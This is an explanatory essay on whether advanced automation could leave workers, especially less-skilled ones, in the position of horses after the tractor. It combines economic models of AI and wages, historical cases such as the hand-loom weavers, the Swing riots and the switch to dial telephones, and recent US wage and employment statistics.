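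The argument also depends on labour staying in fixed supply. If firms can build robots that do everything people do, they can in effect produce more labour, just as breeders produced more horses. Caselli and Manning expect that wages would then fall to zero, but so would the prices of all goods, resulting in "total abundance". They add that an economy could not reach this state instantly and that their model cannot describe the transition.

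### Poorer generations

Motor taxis replaced the horses that pulled coaches but still needed drivers, whereas self-driving cars don't. Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, use this example to argue that machines, which used to complement unskilled workers, have begun to replace them. In their model, better machines can make every later generation worse off.

People in the model live for two periods. When young, they are unskilled and save half of their pay. They invest these savings in machines and in their own skills, and live off the returns when they are old. Output is

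*Q* = 10 × *N*^0.6 × *S*^0.4, where *N* = *L* + *uM*

*S* is skilled labour, *L* is unskilled labour (always 1), *M* is the number of machines and *u* is how many unskilled workers one machine can replace. The paper gives both exponents as 0.5, but its results match 0.6 and 0.4. The young are paid their marginal product, which is 6 × (*S*/*N*)^0.4.

At first *u* is 1, *M* is 1.13 and *S* is 1.42, so *N* is 2.13 and the young earn 5.10. Then machines unexpectedly become ten times as good. *N* jumps to 12.3 and the pay of the young drops to 2.53. Total output almost triples, and the old enjoy a boom because they own the machines and the skills. But the young save half as much as before, so the economy has fewer machines and less skill in the next period. The economy eventually settles with output 25 percent higher than at the start and the pay of the young 60 percent lower, at 2.03.

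Sachs and Kotlikoff blame much of the lasting damage on the fall in saving. Saving seems to play a smaller role in their example, because pay reaches 2.03 one period after the shock and stays there while savings are still shrinking. Savers divide their money so that machines and skills earn the same return, which fixes the ratio of *S* to *N* and therefore the pay of the young. If people saved more, output would rise but unskilled pay would not, because each machine replaces ten unskilled workers however many machines there are. Caselli and Manning's result doesn't apply here because they assume a constant return on saving, while in this example it roughly quadruples.

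In the general version of the model, better machines lower unskilled pay if

*ε*(ML) > *ε*(SN) ÷ *θ*

Here *ε*(ML) is the elasticity of substitution between machines and unskilled workers, which measures how easily firms can switch between them. *ε*(SN) is the same measure for skilled workers and the combined output of machines and unskilled workers, and *θ* is skilled workers' share of income. If *ε*(SN) is 1 and *θ* is 0.4, unskilled pay falls when *ε*(ML) is above 2.5. So machines can hurt unskilled workers without being perfect substitutes for them. Sachs and Kotlikoff also show that a transfer from the old generation's windfall to the young could leave every generation better off.

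### Pay that rises before it collapses

Korinek and Suh rank atomistic tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do more and more of the list. People and machines are equally good at any task that both can do, and every product needs all of the tasks. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output is

*Y* = *A* ÷ [Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²/*L*]

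Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* is the amount of capital (measured so that one unit does as much work as one person), *L* is the number of workers and *A* is the general level of technology. The formula holds until Φ reaches *K*/(*K* + *L*). Beyond that point, output is *A*(*K* + *L*), and a worker earns the same as a unit of capital.

The table works this out for an economy with four units of capital per worker. Output and pay both start at 100.

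| Tasks machines can do | Output | Pay per worker | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 30% | 195 | 187 | 96% |
| 55% | 360 | 262 | 73% |
| 70% | 471 | 199 | 42% |
| 80% | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| 100% | 500 | 100 | 20% |

Pay rises at first because machines free people to concentrate on the remaining tasks, which are scarce and essential. Once machines can do about 55 percent of tasks, pay starts to fall because workers are competing for work in too few tasks. It returns to its starting level when machines can do 80 percent of tasks, even though the rest still require people.

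More capital would delay the fall. With nine units of capital per worker instead of four, pay would be 324 when machines can do 80 percent of tasks. Korinek and Suh therefore describe the outcome as a race between automation and investment. In another example, with ten units of capital per worker and tasks that are harder to substitute for one another, pay rises steeply until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks and then falls by about 85 percent. Rising wages would not rule out such a fall, just as the growing number of horses in 1901 did not rule out their later decline.

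They simulate four scenarios:

- Business as usual: machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks every year, but never all of them. Output grows by about 2 percent a year, and pay rises nearly as fast.
- Full automation in 20 years: pay grows slightly at first, then collapses before machines can do everything.
- Full automation in five years: pay collapses after about three years.
- A burst of automation followed by slow progress: pay collapses, but starts to recover around year nine, when there is enough capital to make workers scarce again.

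With the values they chose, pay after the collapse is about 64 percent lower than at the start. Someone who earned $100 a day would get $36, too little to cover the $70 of rent, food and bus fares in the earlier example. Output growth settles at 18 percent a year, but pay stays flat unless AI also speeds up research, which would raise *A* and therefore wages. Scarce resources have the opposite effect. If a fixed resource such as land or minerals receives 10 percent of income, pay peaks after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and workers are no longer scarce after 25.

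Which of these scenarios applies depends largely on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. Korinek and Suh suggest that there is, because the brain can perform only a finite amount of computation. The timing is much less certain, since their range of 5 to 20 years comes from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023.

In an extension of the model, workers differ in the most complex task they can do. Those whose most complex task can already be done by a machine earn no more than a unit of capital, while a shrinking group at the top earns more and more. Complexity here means difficulty for a machine, so workers with few marketable skills are not necessarily the ones who lose out. One of Korinek and Suh's examples of a demanding task is walking over uneven ground, and by this measure, as by Leontief's, a gardener may be safer than a bookkeeper.

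### A shrinking share of a growing economy

Restrepo starts from an economy that has already developed AGI and keeps adding computing power. As in the horse and tractor example, a worker's pay cannot exceed the cost of the machines that could do the same work. For an economy with one kind of worker in which machines can do every essential task, total output becomes

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *c* × *H*)

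*Q* is total computing power, *H* is the number of workers, *c* is the computing power needed to do one worker's job and *A* is now the output from one more unit of computing power. Production used to require both people and computers, but their contributions are now added together.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, each of whom does the work of 2 units of computing power, and each unit produces $50 of output a day. Each worker earns $100 a day, and together they earn $10,000. If the economy also has 200 units of computing power, output is $20,000 and workers receive half of it. With 19,800 units, output is $1 million and workers receive 1 percent, but each still earns $100. The labour share can therefore fall almost to zero without wages falling.

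Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹, and that they might eventually reach 10⁵⁴. At the lower estimate for the brain, 3 billion workers' brains perform 3 × 10²⁵ operations per second, far more than today's computers can. If total computing power doubled every two years, the maximum labour share in this formula would fall to 1 percent after about 43 years, or about 56 years at the higher estimate. It could fall sooner if software can do a job with much less computation than a brain uses. The estimate that existing types of chips could run billions of AI agents suggests that this is possible.

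People might still do some work. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs more and more of as it grows, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to expand for the economy to keep growing. Machines eventually do all bottleneck work, which probably includes producing food and energy. Hospitality, crafts and customer support may be supplementary. Fortune (2026) reported this as a prediction that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. Restrepo more cautiously calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated.

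Having work would not mean good pay either. In the model, firms leave supplementary work to people because so many can do it that hiring them costs less than using computing power for the same work. Their pay doesn't rise as the economy grows, so a waiter could keep the same job for life and fall further behind the owners of computers every year.

How workers get to this point depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, firms automate the easiest tasks first, workers move gradually to the remaining tasks, and total pay meanwhile rises. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, a breakthrough can let firms automate it everywhere at once. Pay then drops suddenly for workers who have no other task to move to.

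Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the ownership of capital would matter far more for inequality if capital earned nearly all income. Two firms produce most of America's carrots, but this hardly affects the distribution of income because carrots are such a small part of the economy. The ownership of capital already matters because capital has historically earned 20 to 40 percent of income in rich countries. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that machines will become easy to substitute for workers, but objects that this is only a claim about technology and that the outcome also depends on supply and demand for capital.

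Capital may also pass into foreign ownership, where a wealth tax on residents cannot reach it. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, models countries in which this happens gradually and the tax base shrinks. Such a country could have highly productive machines and still find it hard to support people whose work earns little. The simulation compares outcomes under different conditions and does not forecast which will occur.

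### Customers who want a human being

In all of these models, work has value only for what it produces. If customers care who does the work, a machine cannot fully replace a person even when it performs just as well.

Trammell shows how strong this effect could be in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose people's satisfaction is

*u* = 10 × (1 − *e*^−*K*) + (1 − *e*^−*L*)

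where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods per person and *L* is the quantity of human-made services. Machine-made goods can provide ten times as much satisfaction in total, but people eventually have so many of them that another one is worth almost nothing. If *L* stays at 1, human services receive 12 percent of spending when *K* is 2, 52 percent when it is 5 and 99 percent when it is 10. A mild preference for human work is enough to give workers nearly all income, because there are only so many people while the number of machines keeps growing.

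Trammell nevertheless thinks this is unlikely to happen. Land and historical artefacts will also stay scarce. Armies compete with other armies, and lawyers with other lawyers, so they may never have enough equipment or computing power. People might also want ever more years of life, or products nobody has invented yet. In Patel's interview, Trammell imagined a Mongolian of the distant past predicting what people would buy in a rich, automated economy. If the Mongolian assumed that the range of goods would never change, he would naturally predict that everyone would soon have enough yogurt, yurts and horses, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. In fact people found many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

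Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, was more hopeful in the same interview. He argued that singers and ballerinas are the wrong examples, because many ordinary jobs include a part that customers want a person to do. A machine could do a doctor's paperwork and even make the diagnosis, but patients might still pay a doctor to explain it. In an experiment Imas described, people offered much more real money for an art print made by a person than for one made by AI, provided it was the only copy. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print dropped a lot, but the price of the AI print didn't change. So people do seem to value a connection with the maker, but the extra value may shrink when human-made things are plentiful, as they would be if millions of displaced workers started making them.

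Restrepo doubts that the preference for human workers would survive a large enough difference in quality. Few parents would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor because it lacked the human touch. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society may reserve for people, such as priest and judge. They note that reserving these jobs could become hard to defend if AI judges were clearly fairer, or hard to enforce if customers could not tell a robot from a person.

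Horses offer a rough precedent. People still wanted them for racing and riding, but around 2000 the United States had roughly 90 percent fewer horses per person than in 1910, even by the higher estimate of how far their numbers had recovered. The racing and riding jobs also went to different horses, since few owners wanted an old plough horse for racing and the recovery came decades after most of the plough horses had died.

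Counting hours gives one estimate of possible human employment. If every adult bought one hour of undivided human attention a day, those 7 hours a week per adult would employ about 18 percent of adults for 40 hours a week. To employ 60 percent, each adult would have to buy nearly three and a half hours a day. Some customers, such as small children and frail old people, need far more than that, and people might also pay extra for human work they never see, such as cooking. But customers' time is limited. As Trammell points out, most people wouldn't go back to slow, bumpy rides on horses even if the rides were free, and an hour spent with a human entertainer can't be spent with a machine that might be much better.

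Workers' total pay depends on how much people spend on human work, as well as on hours. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of American output, and wages in the sector are less than 0.6 percent of output. All wages together are about 60 percent of output, so the sector accounts for roughly 1 percent of what workers earn. If people in a fully automated economy spent 0.6 percent of their income on human work, total pay would match today's only after output had grown a hundredfold. At Korinek and Suh's growth rate of 18 percent a year, that would take about 28 years. If output had grown only tenfold, people would have to spend 6 percent of their income on human work for total pay to match today's.

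These totals give little information about who would earn the money. A recording or broadcast lets one performer serve millions of people, so a few stars could receive most of the money. Carers, waiters and hairdressers serve only a few customers at a time, so spending on their services would spread the income more widely and could help people with little schooling. Night cleaners, shelf-stackers and farm labourers are less likely to benefit, because customers rarely meet them and have little reason to care whether a person did the work.

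### Workers as customers

Full automation could continue even if people without wages could not buy what the machines produce. Horses also created demand, since farmers grew feed for them. Their disappearance hurt those farmers, but it didn't stop others from buying tractors.

When automation reduces wages, the money firms save goes to their owners. Suppose an economy produces goods worth $100, of which workers receive $60 and owners $40. If automation cuts total wages to $10 and output stays the same, owners receive $90. Total income is still $100, which is enough to buy everything the economy produces. Owners might not want more groceries, but they can buy houses, medical research or more machines. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, once machines can do everything, owners invest about 56 percent of output in new capital, so firms that make machines and power stations have plenty of customers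 even though wages are a tiny part of income.

Such investment must eventually serve some purpose, but owners may have goals other than selling cheap goods to workers, such as living longer, exploring space, giving money away or becoming richer than their rivals. Trammell shows that a single person who never tires of accumulating capital could in principle drive the capital share of income toward 100 percent.

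The worry is more reasonable for a transition. If wages fell quickly and owners neither spent nor invested their extra money, firms would sell less and lay off more people. Governments and central banks can respond as they do in other recessions, with public spending and lower interest rates, though not always quickly enough. Businesses that sell mainly to poorer people would also lose customers permanently, and their staff are often poorly paid.

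A firm has little reason to keep workers just because they are also its customers. A supermarket that replaces a cashier saves the whole wage but loses only the small part of it that the cashier would have spent there. Owners as a group could also do without workers' spending if they bought or invested enough themselves. So the need for customers does little to protect workers with few marketable skills.

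## Historical cases of workers displaced by machines

Unlike horses, people who lose their work to a machine have to find another way to earn a living. Economic historians have studied how workers in several occupations fared, from British spinners in the late eighteenth century to American telephone operators between the world wars.

### Spinners and hand-loom weavers

Before factories, spinning wool, flax or cotton into yarn was one of the most common jobs in Britain. Schneider (2024) estimates in *Technological Unemployment in the British Industrial Revolution* that it employed up to 8 percent of the population by about 1770. Nearly all spinners were women and children working at home with simple equipment (Humphries and Schneider, *Stranded spinsters*). Machines then made yarn so quickly that hand spinners could not compete. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours in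 the early 1700s, 2,000 hours with the machine Samuel Crompton introduced around 1780, and 300 hours by about 1795 (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*).

Cheap yarn greatly increased the demand for weavers. Weaving on a hand loom was easy to learn, cost little to start and could be done at home, so many former spinners took it up. Workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779 but did not try to stop them again. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, thought the resistance ended because growing trade soon created work for anyone the machines displaced.

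That was probably true in the cotton districts, but not everywhere. In the early 1830s, 1,563 parishes answered a survey for the Poor Law Commission. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, reports that 34 percent of them had little or irregular work for women and 14 percent had none. Several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked about it. Women had spun all over the country, while the new weaving jobs were concentrated in places like Lancashire, and a farm labourer's wife in the south could not easily move there. By the 1830s many of the women without work would have been too young to have lost a spinning job themselves, but they would have grown up to spin if the work had still existed.

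Hand-loom weavers did very well for a while. *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) cites estimates that their number grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, and that their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. (A pound was 240 pence.) Then factories began using power looms, each of which could produce more cloth than 10 to 20 hand weavers, according to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* By 1830 weekly pay was back to 75 pence, and by 1850 only 43,000 weavers were left.

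Pay fell long before most weavers left the trade. Adjusted for prices, it more than halved between 1806 and 1820, when there were still far more weavers than in 1780. Similarly, the price of American horses halved after 1915 while most of them were still working. Power looms may not explain all of the early fall in weavers' pay, since almost anyone who needed work could learn to weave, and the number of weavers had increased more than sixfold.

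By 1820 hand weavers earned less than cotton factory workers, who were paid about 120 pence, but the factories needed far fewer people. Factory work also meant long hours under close supervision, which many weavers disliked after working at home. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, recounts that in the 1840s Friedrich Engels found Manchester's remaining hand weavers working up to 18 hours a day and barely surviving.

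The weavers had repeatedly complained to Parliament about their wages, with little result. Fewer than 10 percent of British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform. Cavalry charged the crowd and killed up to 18 people in the Peterloo Massacre. Acemoglu and Johnson think events like these helped change Ricardo's mind about machinery. Manchester gained its own members of Parliament in 1832. Parliament set effective limits on child labour in factories in 1833, and in the 1840s it repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept food expensive. These reforms helped later workers more than they helped the weavers, whose pay had already collapsed.

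### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

Farm labourers in the south and east of England had fewer alternatives than Lancashire spinners. In winter many of them threshed grain, beating it with a flail to loosen it from the husks. The work needed stamina but little training, and it provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and such machines spread faster after 1810 as they became cheaper and more reliable. A horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive. Women and boys could run it, so the men lost their winter work partly to horses, much as Ricardo and Senior had feared.

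In August 1830 riots broke out in Kent and spread across the country. More than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities followed over the next two years. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. The riots take their name from "Captain Swing", the imaginary leader whose name appeared on threatening letters to farmers.

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned the machines. Most of these advertisements would have offered a farm that had one or listed a manufacturer's customers. They added machines recorded in agricultural surveys and compared the machines' locations with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. There were riots in 26.1 percent of the parishes with a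 machine and 13.6 percent of the others.

This comparison could mislead if, for example, farmers avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and they also had fewer riots. Farmers' fear of unrest could not have affected the soil, so it cannot explain the link between soil and riots. From these soil differences, they estimate that each additional machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots, compared with about 0.4 in the simpler analysis.

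The higher estimate probably overstates the effect of each machine, because most machines never appeared in the newspapers. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertisements that mentioned one. If the records include about one machine in nine, the effect of each real machine is closer to 0.7 riots. The method also assumes that soil affected riots only through the use of machines. Wheat-growing parishes may have differed in other ways, but they had no more unrest than others before 1830 and spent about as much on poor relief. So the machines probably caused many of the riots, though the number per machine is uncertain.

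The loss of work is harder to measure. Caprettini and Voth give winter unemployment as 7.6 percent where threshing machines had spread and 5.5 percent elsewhere. These figures are probably the *increase* in unemployment from summer to winter, because average winter unemployment in their data was 12.8 percent. Either way, the gap is about 2 percentage points, and the machines made no difference in summer. The gap seems small given that threshing had provided up to half of winter income, but a labourer who lost months of threshing and found only occasional work may not have counted as unemployed.

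The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns as in the rest. Labourers who could leave to work in town had less reason to riot. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed most of the common land, on which labourers had often kept a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive because they come from the simpler analysis.

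The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The riots may still have delayed mechanisation. According to the summary of an earlier version of the study *Rage Against the Machines*, the adoption of new technology and the rate of patenting slowed for decades in the areas where the rioters had been active. Even so, hand threshing had largely disappeared by the 1860s.

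### Farm workers and people who worked with horses

Tractors in the United States displaced far more people than the threshing machine had, but they did so over about fifty years. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving 3.44 billion hours of farm labour a year. About half of this comes from a USDA estimate that in 1944 farmers and their workers spent 940 million fewer hours in the fields, and 760 million fewer looking after horses and mules, than they had in a year around 1920.

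Olmstead and Rhode calculated the other half, the additional savings between 1944 and 1959, themselves. By then, the labour saved by tractors was hard to separate from the labour saved by the harvesting machines they pulled, so they credited tractors with three-quarters of the 1.55 billion hours saved on pre-harvest work and none of the 2.12 billion saved on harvesting. They then added the further fall in time spent on animal care and subtracted the time spent repairing tractors, which gave 1.74 billion hours. At 2,000 hours a year per worker, the total of 3.44 billion hours equals the work of 1.72 million people, or 27.3 percent of the decline in farm employment since 1910.

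This is a cautious estimate. If tractors also account for the rest of the labour saved before the harvest and a quarter of that saved during it, the total is about 2.2 million workers, or roughly a third of the decline. Most of the decline must therefore have had other causes, such as the harvesting machines themselves and better-paid jobs in towns.

These figures measure labour saved, not people dismissed. American farms had only about two workers each, including the farmer and any relatives who helped, so people often left farming because a family gave up its farm or a son or daughter did not take it over. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that without tractors there would have been at least 956,000 more farms in 1960.

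After the Second World War, according to White, many people who left farms moved to growing cities and took jobs in manufacturing and services, while millions of others stayed in the countryside and worked part-time or full-time off the farm. White estimates that the United States would have been almost 10 percent poorer in 1955 without the tractor. These estimates do not follow individuals, so they do not show what happened to any particular farmhand's pay.

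Some places lost much more than others. The mechanical cotton picker, which depended on tractor power, worked best in the dry fields of west Texas. Cotton growing moved west, and many people left the Deep South. On the Plains, small market towns almost disappeared as their customers moved away. Olmstead and Rhode think the fall in crop prices, to which tractors contributed, added to the pressure on the government to support farmers.

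There is much less evidence about people who worked with horses for a living. Teamsters had the best prospects because lorries also needed drivers, and a teamster who learned to drive one could still use his knowledge of the streets, loads and customers. A groom's skills were mostly about horses, and garages had no equivalent job. Knowable Magazine notes that carriage makers, horse breeders and stable owners disappeared while jobs opened up in the oil industry, motels and drive-in cinemas. This does not show that grooms got the new jobs, and there seem to be no studies that follow grooms or stable owners from one census to the next.

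Between 1944 and 1960, the annual time spent caring for horses and mules on farms fell by 683 million hours. That is equivalent to about 340,000 full-time jobs, but most of it was a daily chore for farmers rather than anyone's occupation. Farmers could use the time for other work or rest.

### Telephone operators

The best evidence on individual workers comes from the American telephone network. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 about 4 percent of young, white, US-born working women had this job. It paid better than many alternatives, and employers looked for good hearing, quick arithmetic and usually a high school education. AT&T, which ran most of the network, then began installing equipment that let customers dial local calls themselves. It took two or three years to prepare an exchange for dialling but only minutes to switch it over.

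Cities switched to dial telephones at different times, often for reasons unrelated to their job markets. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, a similar town 10 miles away, in 1939. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses these differences to study 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. The number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as a city switched. This removed nearly 2 percent of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women. It probably affected many more of them, because up to 40 percent of operators left each year and were replaced.

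Feigenbaum and Gross traced women who were already operators from one census to the next to find out what happened to them. Many had changed their names when they married, so the researchers used family trees that amateur genealogists had put online to follow about 27,000 operators. They compared each one with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhood.

Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those whose city had not. The effect was larger for women over 25, and roughly half of those who lost their jobs because of the switch were not working. Women who had work were about 10 percentage points more likely to be in an occupation that paid less than their earlier one, and their occupations paid about 5 percent less than they otherwise would have. They were also more likely to have moved away.

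Some women lost more than these averages suggest, because the averages include the many operators who would have left within ten years anyway. The pay figures also use women's typical earnings in each occupation in 1940, so they don't show whether a woman earned less than others in her occupation. A 1933 report by the US Women's Bureau surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs elsewhere, including in shops, offices and factories, which leaves 27 with neither. Many had been unemployed for a time and were earning less. The telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find work for them.

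Younger women did much better. Those who reached working age after their city had switched were as likely to have a job as young women in other cities. More of them became typists and secretaries, jobs that paid about as well as operating a switchboard, and some took lower-paid work in restaurants. Most of the additional secretaries worked in local industries that had not employed any before, so Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for women who would once have become operators. Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence that wages fell, although wage data for the period are limited. The recovery was weaker in cities that depended on manufacturing and during the Great Depression.

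This evidence is encouraging, but it is mainly about women with fairly good options. AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940, and most of its operators had more schooling than farm labourers or cleaners of the time.

### Allen's pause in wages

In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) found a similar delay for British workers as a whole. By his figures, output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, but real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose 90 percent and real wages rose 123 percent. Allen named the earlier period after Engels, whose book on the English working class appeared in 1845.

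Allen argues that new technology made capital more valuable, so profits rose. Factory owners invested much of their profit in more buildings and machines. Once there was enough capital for the new technology, wages began to keep up with output. Korinek and Suh describe a similar race between automation and investment, although in Allen's account investment eventually outpaces automation.

Economists disagree about both the wages and the explanation. Clark estimates that real wages rose 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840, and Humphries and Weisdorf estimate 35 percent. Allen is unconvinced by Clark's figures, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either series to Allen's. But even using Allen's wage data, Crafts disputes that workers' share of national income fell.

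The dispute depends on which prices are used to adjust wages. Suppose a mill worker's wage and the price of bread stay the same while the price of cloth halves. A worker who spends everything on bread is no better off, but the mill owner has to sell twice as much cloth to pay the wage. Something similar happened in Britain, where cotton cloth and other manufactured goods became much cheaper while workers spent most of their pay on other things. Crafts calculates that between 1770 and 1840 output per worker rose 43.9 percent, while wages rose 27.1 percent when adjusted for the prices of what workers bought and 39.8 percent when adjusted for the prices of what the country produced.

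Only the second measure of wages is relevant to how income was divided. Using it, Crafts finds that the labour share rose slightly, from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 60.2 percent in 1860. In Allen's estimates, the share starts at the same level but falls to 44.4 percent. Crafts agrees that profits took a growing share of income, but mostly from the share that went to landowners. On this view, wages grew slowly because productivity grew slowly and the population grew fast. Steam engines contributed almost nothing to productivity growth before 1830.

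Crafts's argument about the labour share seems persuasive, since it uses newer data and the appropriate prices. But it does not make the period look much better for workers, because by the same figures their real earnings rose only 14 percent from 1770 to 1830, longer than most of them would have worked. The argument does more to weaken the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, because it suggests that we can learn little from the period about what happens when machines make an economy grow quickly at workers' expense. Crafts also accepts that some workers suffered terribly from machines, with the hand-loom weavers as the main example.

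### The importance of other work

Most people in these cases, or at least their children, found other work. Unlike horses, they could take up quite different jobs. They moved from spinning to weaving, from farms to factories, and from switchboards to typewriters, although often for less pay or in another town.

Much of the adjustment took place between generations, as young people entered different occupations while older workers stayed in a declining one or stopped working. The decline of horses also began with the young, because people bred fewer foals. Young women who could not become telephone operators, however, became secretaries instead.

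Skill alone does not explain which workers did well. For both spinners and threshers, having other work nearby seems to have mattered most. Spinners in cotton districts and in farming villages had similar skills, but only those in cotton districts could easily become weavers. Labourers near manufacturing towns were no better at threshing than those in remote parishes, but they rioted less over threshing machines.

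In every case, machines still could not do plenty of work, though some displaced workers could not get that work. None of these machines was a general substitute for people, so we cannot infer from these cases how people would fare against one. The closest parallels may be places where displaced workers had almost no alternatives, such as the remote farming parishes of 1830, though even there some labourers could eventually leave for the towns.

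## Statistics on less-skilled workers and on the effects of AI

The pay of hand-loom weavers and the price of farm horses both fell by half while most of the weavers and horses were still working. If workers with few marketable skills were close to being displaced as horses were, their pay would probably fall before their employment did.

### Pay since the 1970s

Clark wrote in 2009 that the real earnings of unskilled Americans had hardly moved in recent decades, but those of less-educated men had fallen. *Skills, Education, and the Rise of Earnings Inequality Among the "Other 99 Percent"* (Autor, 2014) compares the real earnings of people who worked full-time all year in 1980 and 2012. Men who had not finished high school earned 22 percent less in 2012, and men with only a high school diploma earned 11 percent less. Men with college degrees earned between 20 and 56 percent more, depending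 on how long they had studied. Women with little schooling gained slightly.

These comparisons make the decline look somewhat worse than it was. The share of American adults over 25 without a high school diploma has fallen from nearly half in 1970 to less than a tenth now. People who leave school early today are more likely to have had serious difficulties there, so part of the fall in the group's pay reflects a change in who belongs to it. The fall in high school graduates' pay is harder to explain this way, because they are still a very large group.

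Pay at the bottom started to recover around 2014, five years after Clark's article. The Economic Policy Institute, a research group with links to trade unions, estimates that the real hourly wage at the 10th percentile rose by about 15 percent between 2019 and 2024. Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023) find in *The Unexpected Compression* that wage growth after the pandemic reversed roughly a third of the post-1980 increase in the gap between high and low wages. Employers were short of staff, and young workers without degrees moved to better-paid jobs. Many states had also raised their minimum wages.

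Clark was therefore right about the decades before 2009, but his suggestion that the earning power of the unskilled might already have peaked looks premature. Horse prices also recovered a little in the 1930s, but only because breeders had cut supply, whereas wages rose after 2014 because employers were competing for workers, which is consistent with strong demand. The wage gains may not last. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that average hourly wages rose 3 percent in a year while prices rose 3.7 percent, so the average worker's real pay fell.

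### Why fewer men work

In 1964, 97 percent of American men aged 25 to 54 with a high school education or less were in the labour force, meaning they had a job or were looking for one. By 2015, only 83 percent were. Among men with college degrees, the share fell only from 98 to 94 percent. These figures are from *The Long-Term Decline in Prime-Age Male Labor Force Participation* (2016), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers. Economists have several explanations for the decline.

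- Technology: machines took over factory and clerical tasks that had paid men with little schooling fairly well.
- Trade: Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016) estimate that competition from Chinese imports cost the United States 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011.
- Health: the economist Alan Krueger found in 2017 that nearly half of the men outside the labour force took pain medication every day. He estimated that the growth in opioid prescriptions could account for about a fifth of the fall in men's participation since 1999, though some men may have become ill after they lost their work.
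- Disability benefits: the share of men aged 25 to 54 receiving disability insurance rose from 1 percent in 1967 to 3 percent in 2014. Even if none of the additional recipients would otherwise have left work, that is too few to explain most of the decline.
- Minimum wages: a higher minimum can stop an employer from hiring someone whose work is worth less. But Congress left the federal minimum at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990 while prices rose by more than 40 percent, and men's participation kept falling.

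The Council used pay to distinguish between these explanations. If men had mainly stopped wanting to work, employers would have had to raise pay for those who remained. But the pay of less-educated men fell relative to that of others, which suggests that employers wanted fewer of them. Abraham and Kearney (2020) reach a similar conclusion in *Explaining the Decline in the U.S. Employment-to-Population Ratio*, a review of research on the period from 1999 to 2018. They find that, apart from population ageing, Chinese imports and robots had the largest effects of the factors they could measure. Disability benefits mattered less, and minimum wages and prison records made modest contributions.

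The explanations also overlap, because technology, health and benefits can all play a part in one person's leaving work. For example, a factory worker with a bad back may keep his job for years, lose it when the plant installs robots, fail to find another he can physically do, and then apply for disability benefits.

Men outside the labour force are the closest match in present-day statistics to displaced horses, but most of them could find an employer at some wage. Some returned to work when firms were short of staff after 2014. Other income can offer these men little protection, since fewer than a quarter of them had a working wife in 2014.

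### Industrial robots

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo measured the effect of industrial robots on local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. The robots in their data are programmable machines, such as welding arms, that can do several tasks without an operator. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 local labour markets, some with many jobs in industries that later adopted robots, such as car-making, and others with few. To separate the effect of better robots from the troubles of particular American industries, they used the speed at which the same industries had adopted robots in Europe to predict where robots would spread in the United States.

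Employment and wages grew less in the areas that robots affected most. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent, after allowing for the cheaper goods that these areas sold to the rest of the country. Each robot eliminated about 3.3 jobs nationally. The losses were largest in manual factory work and among people without college degrees.

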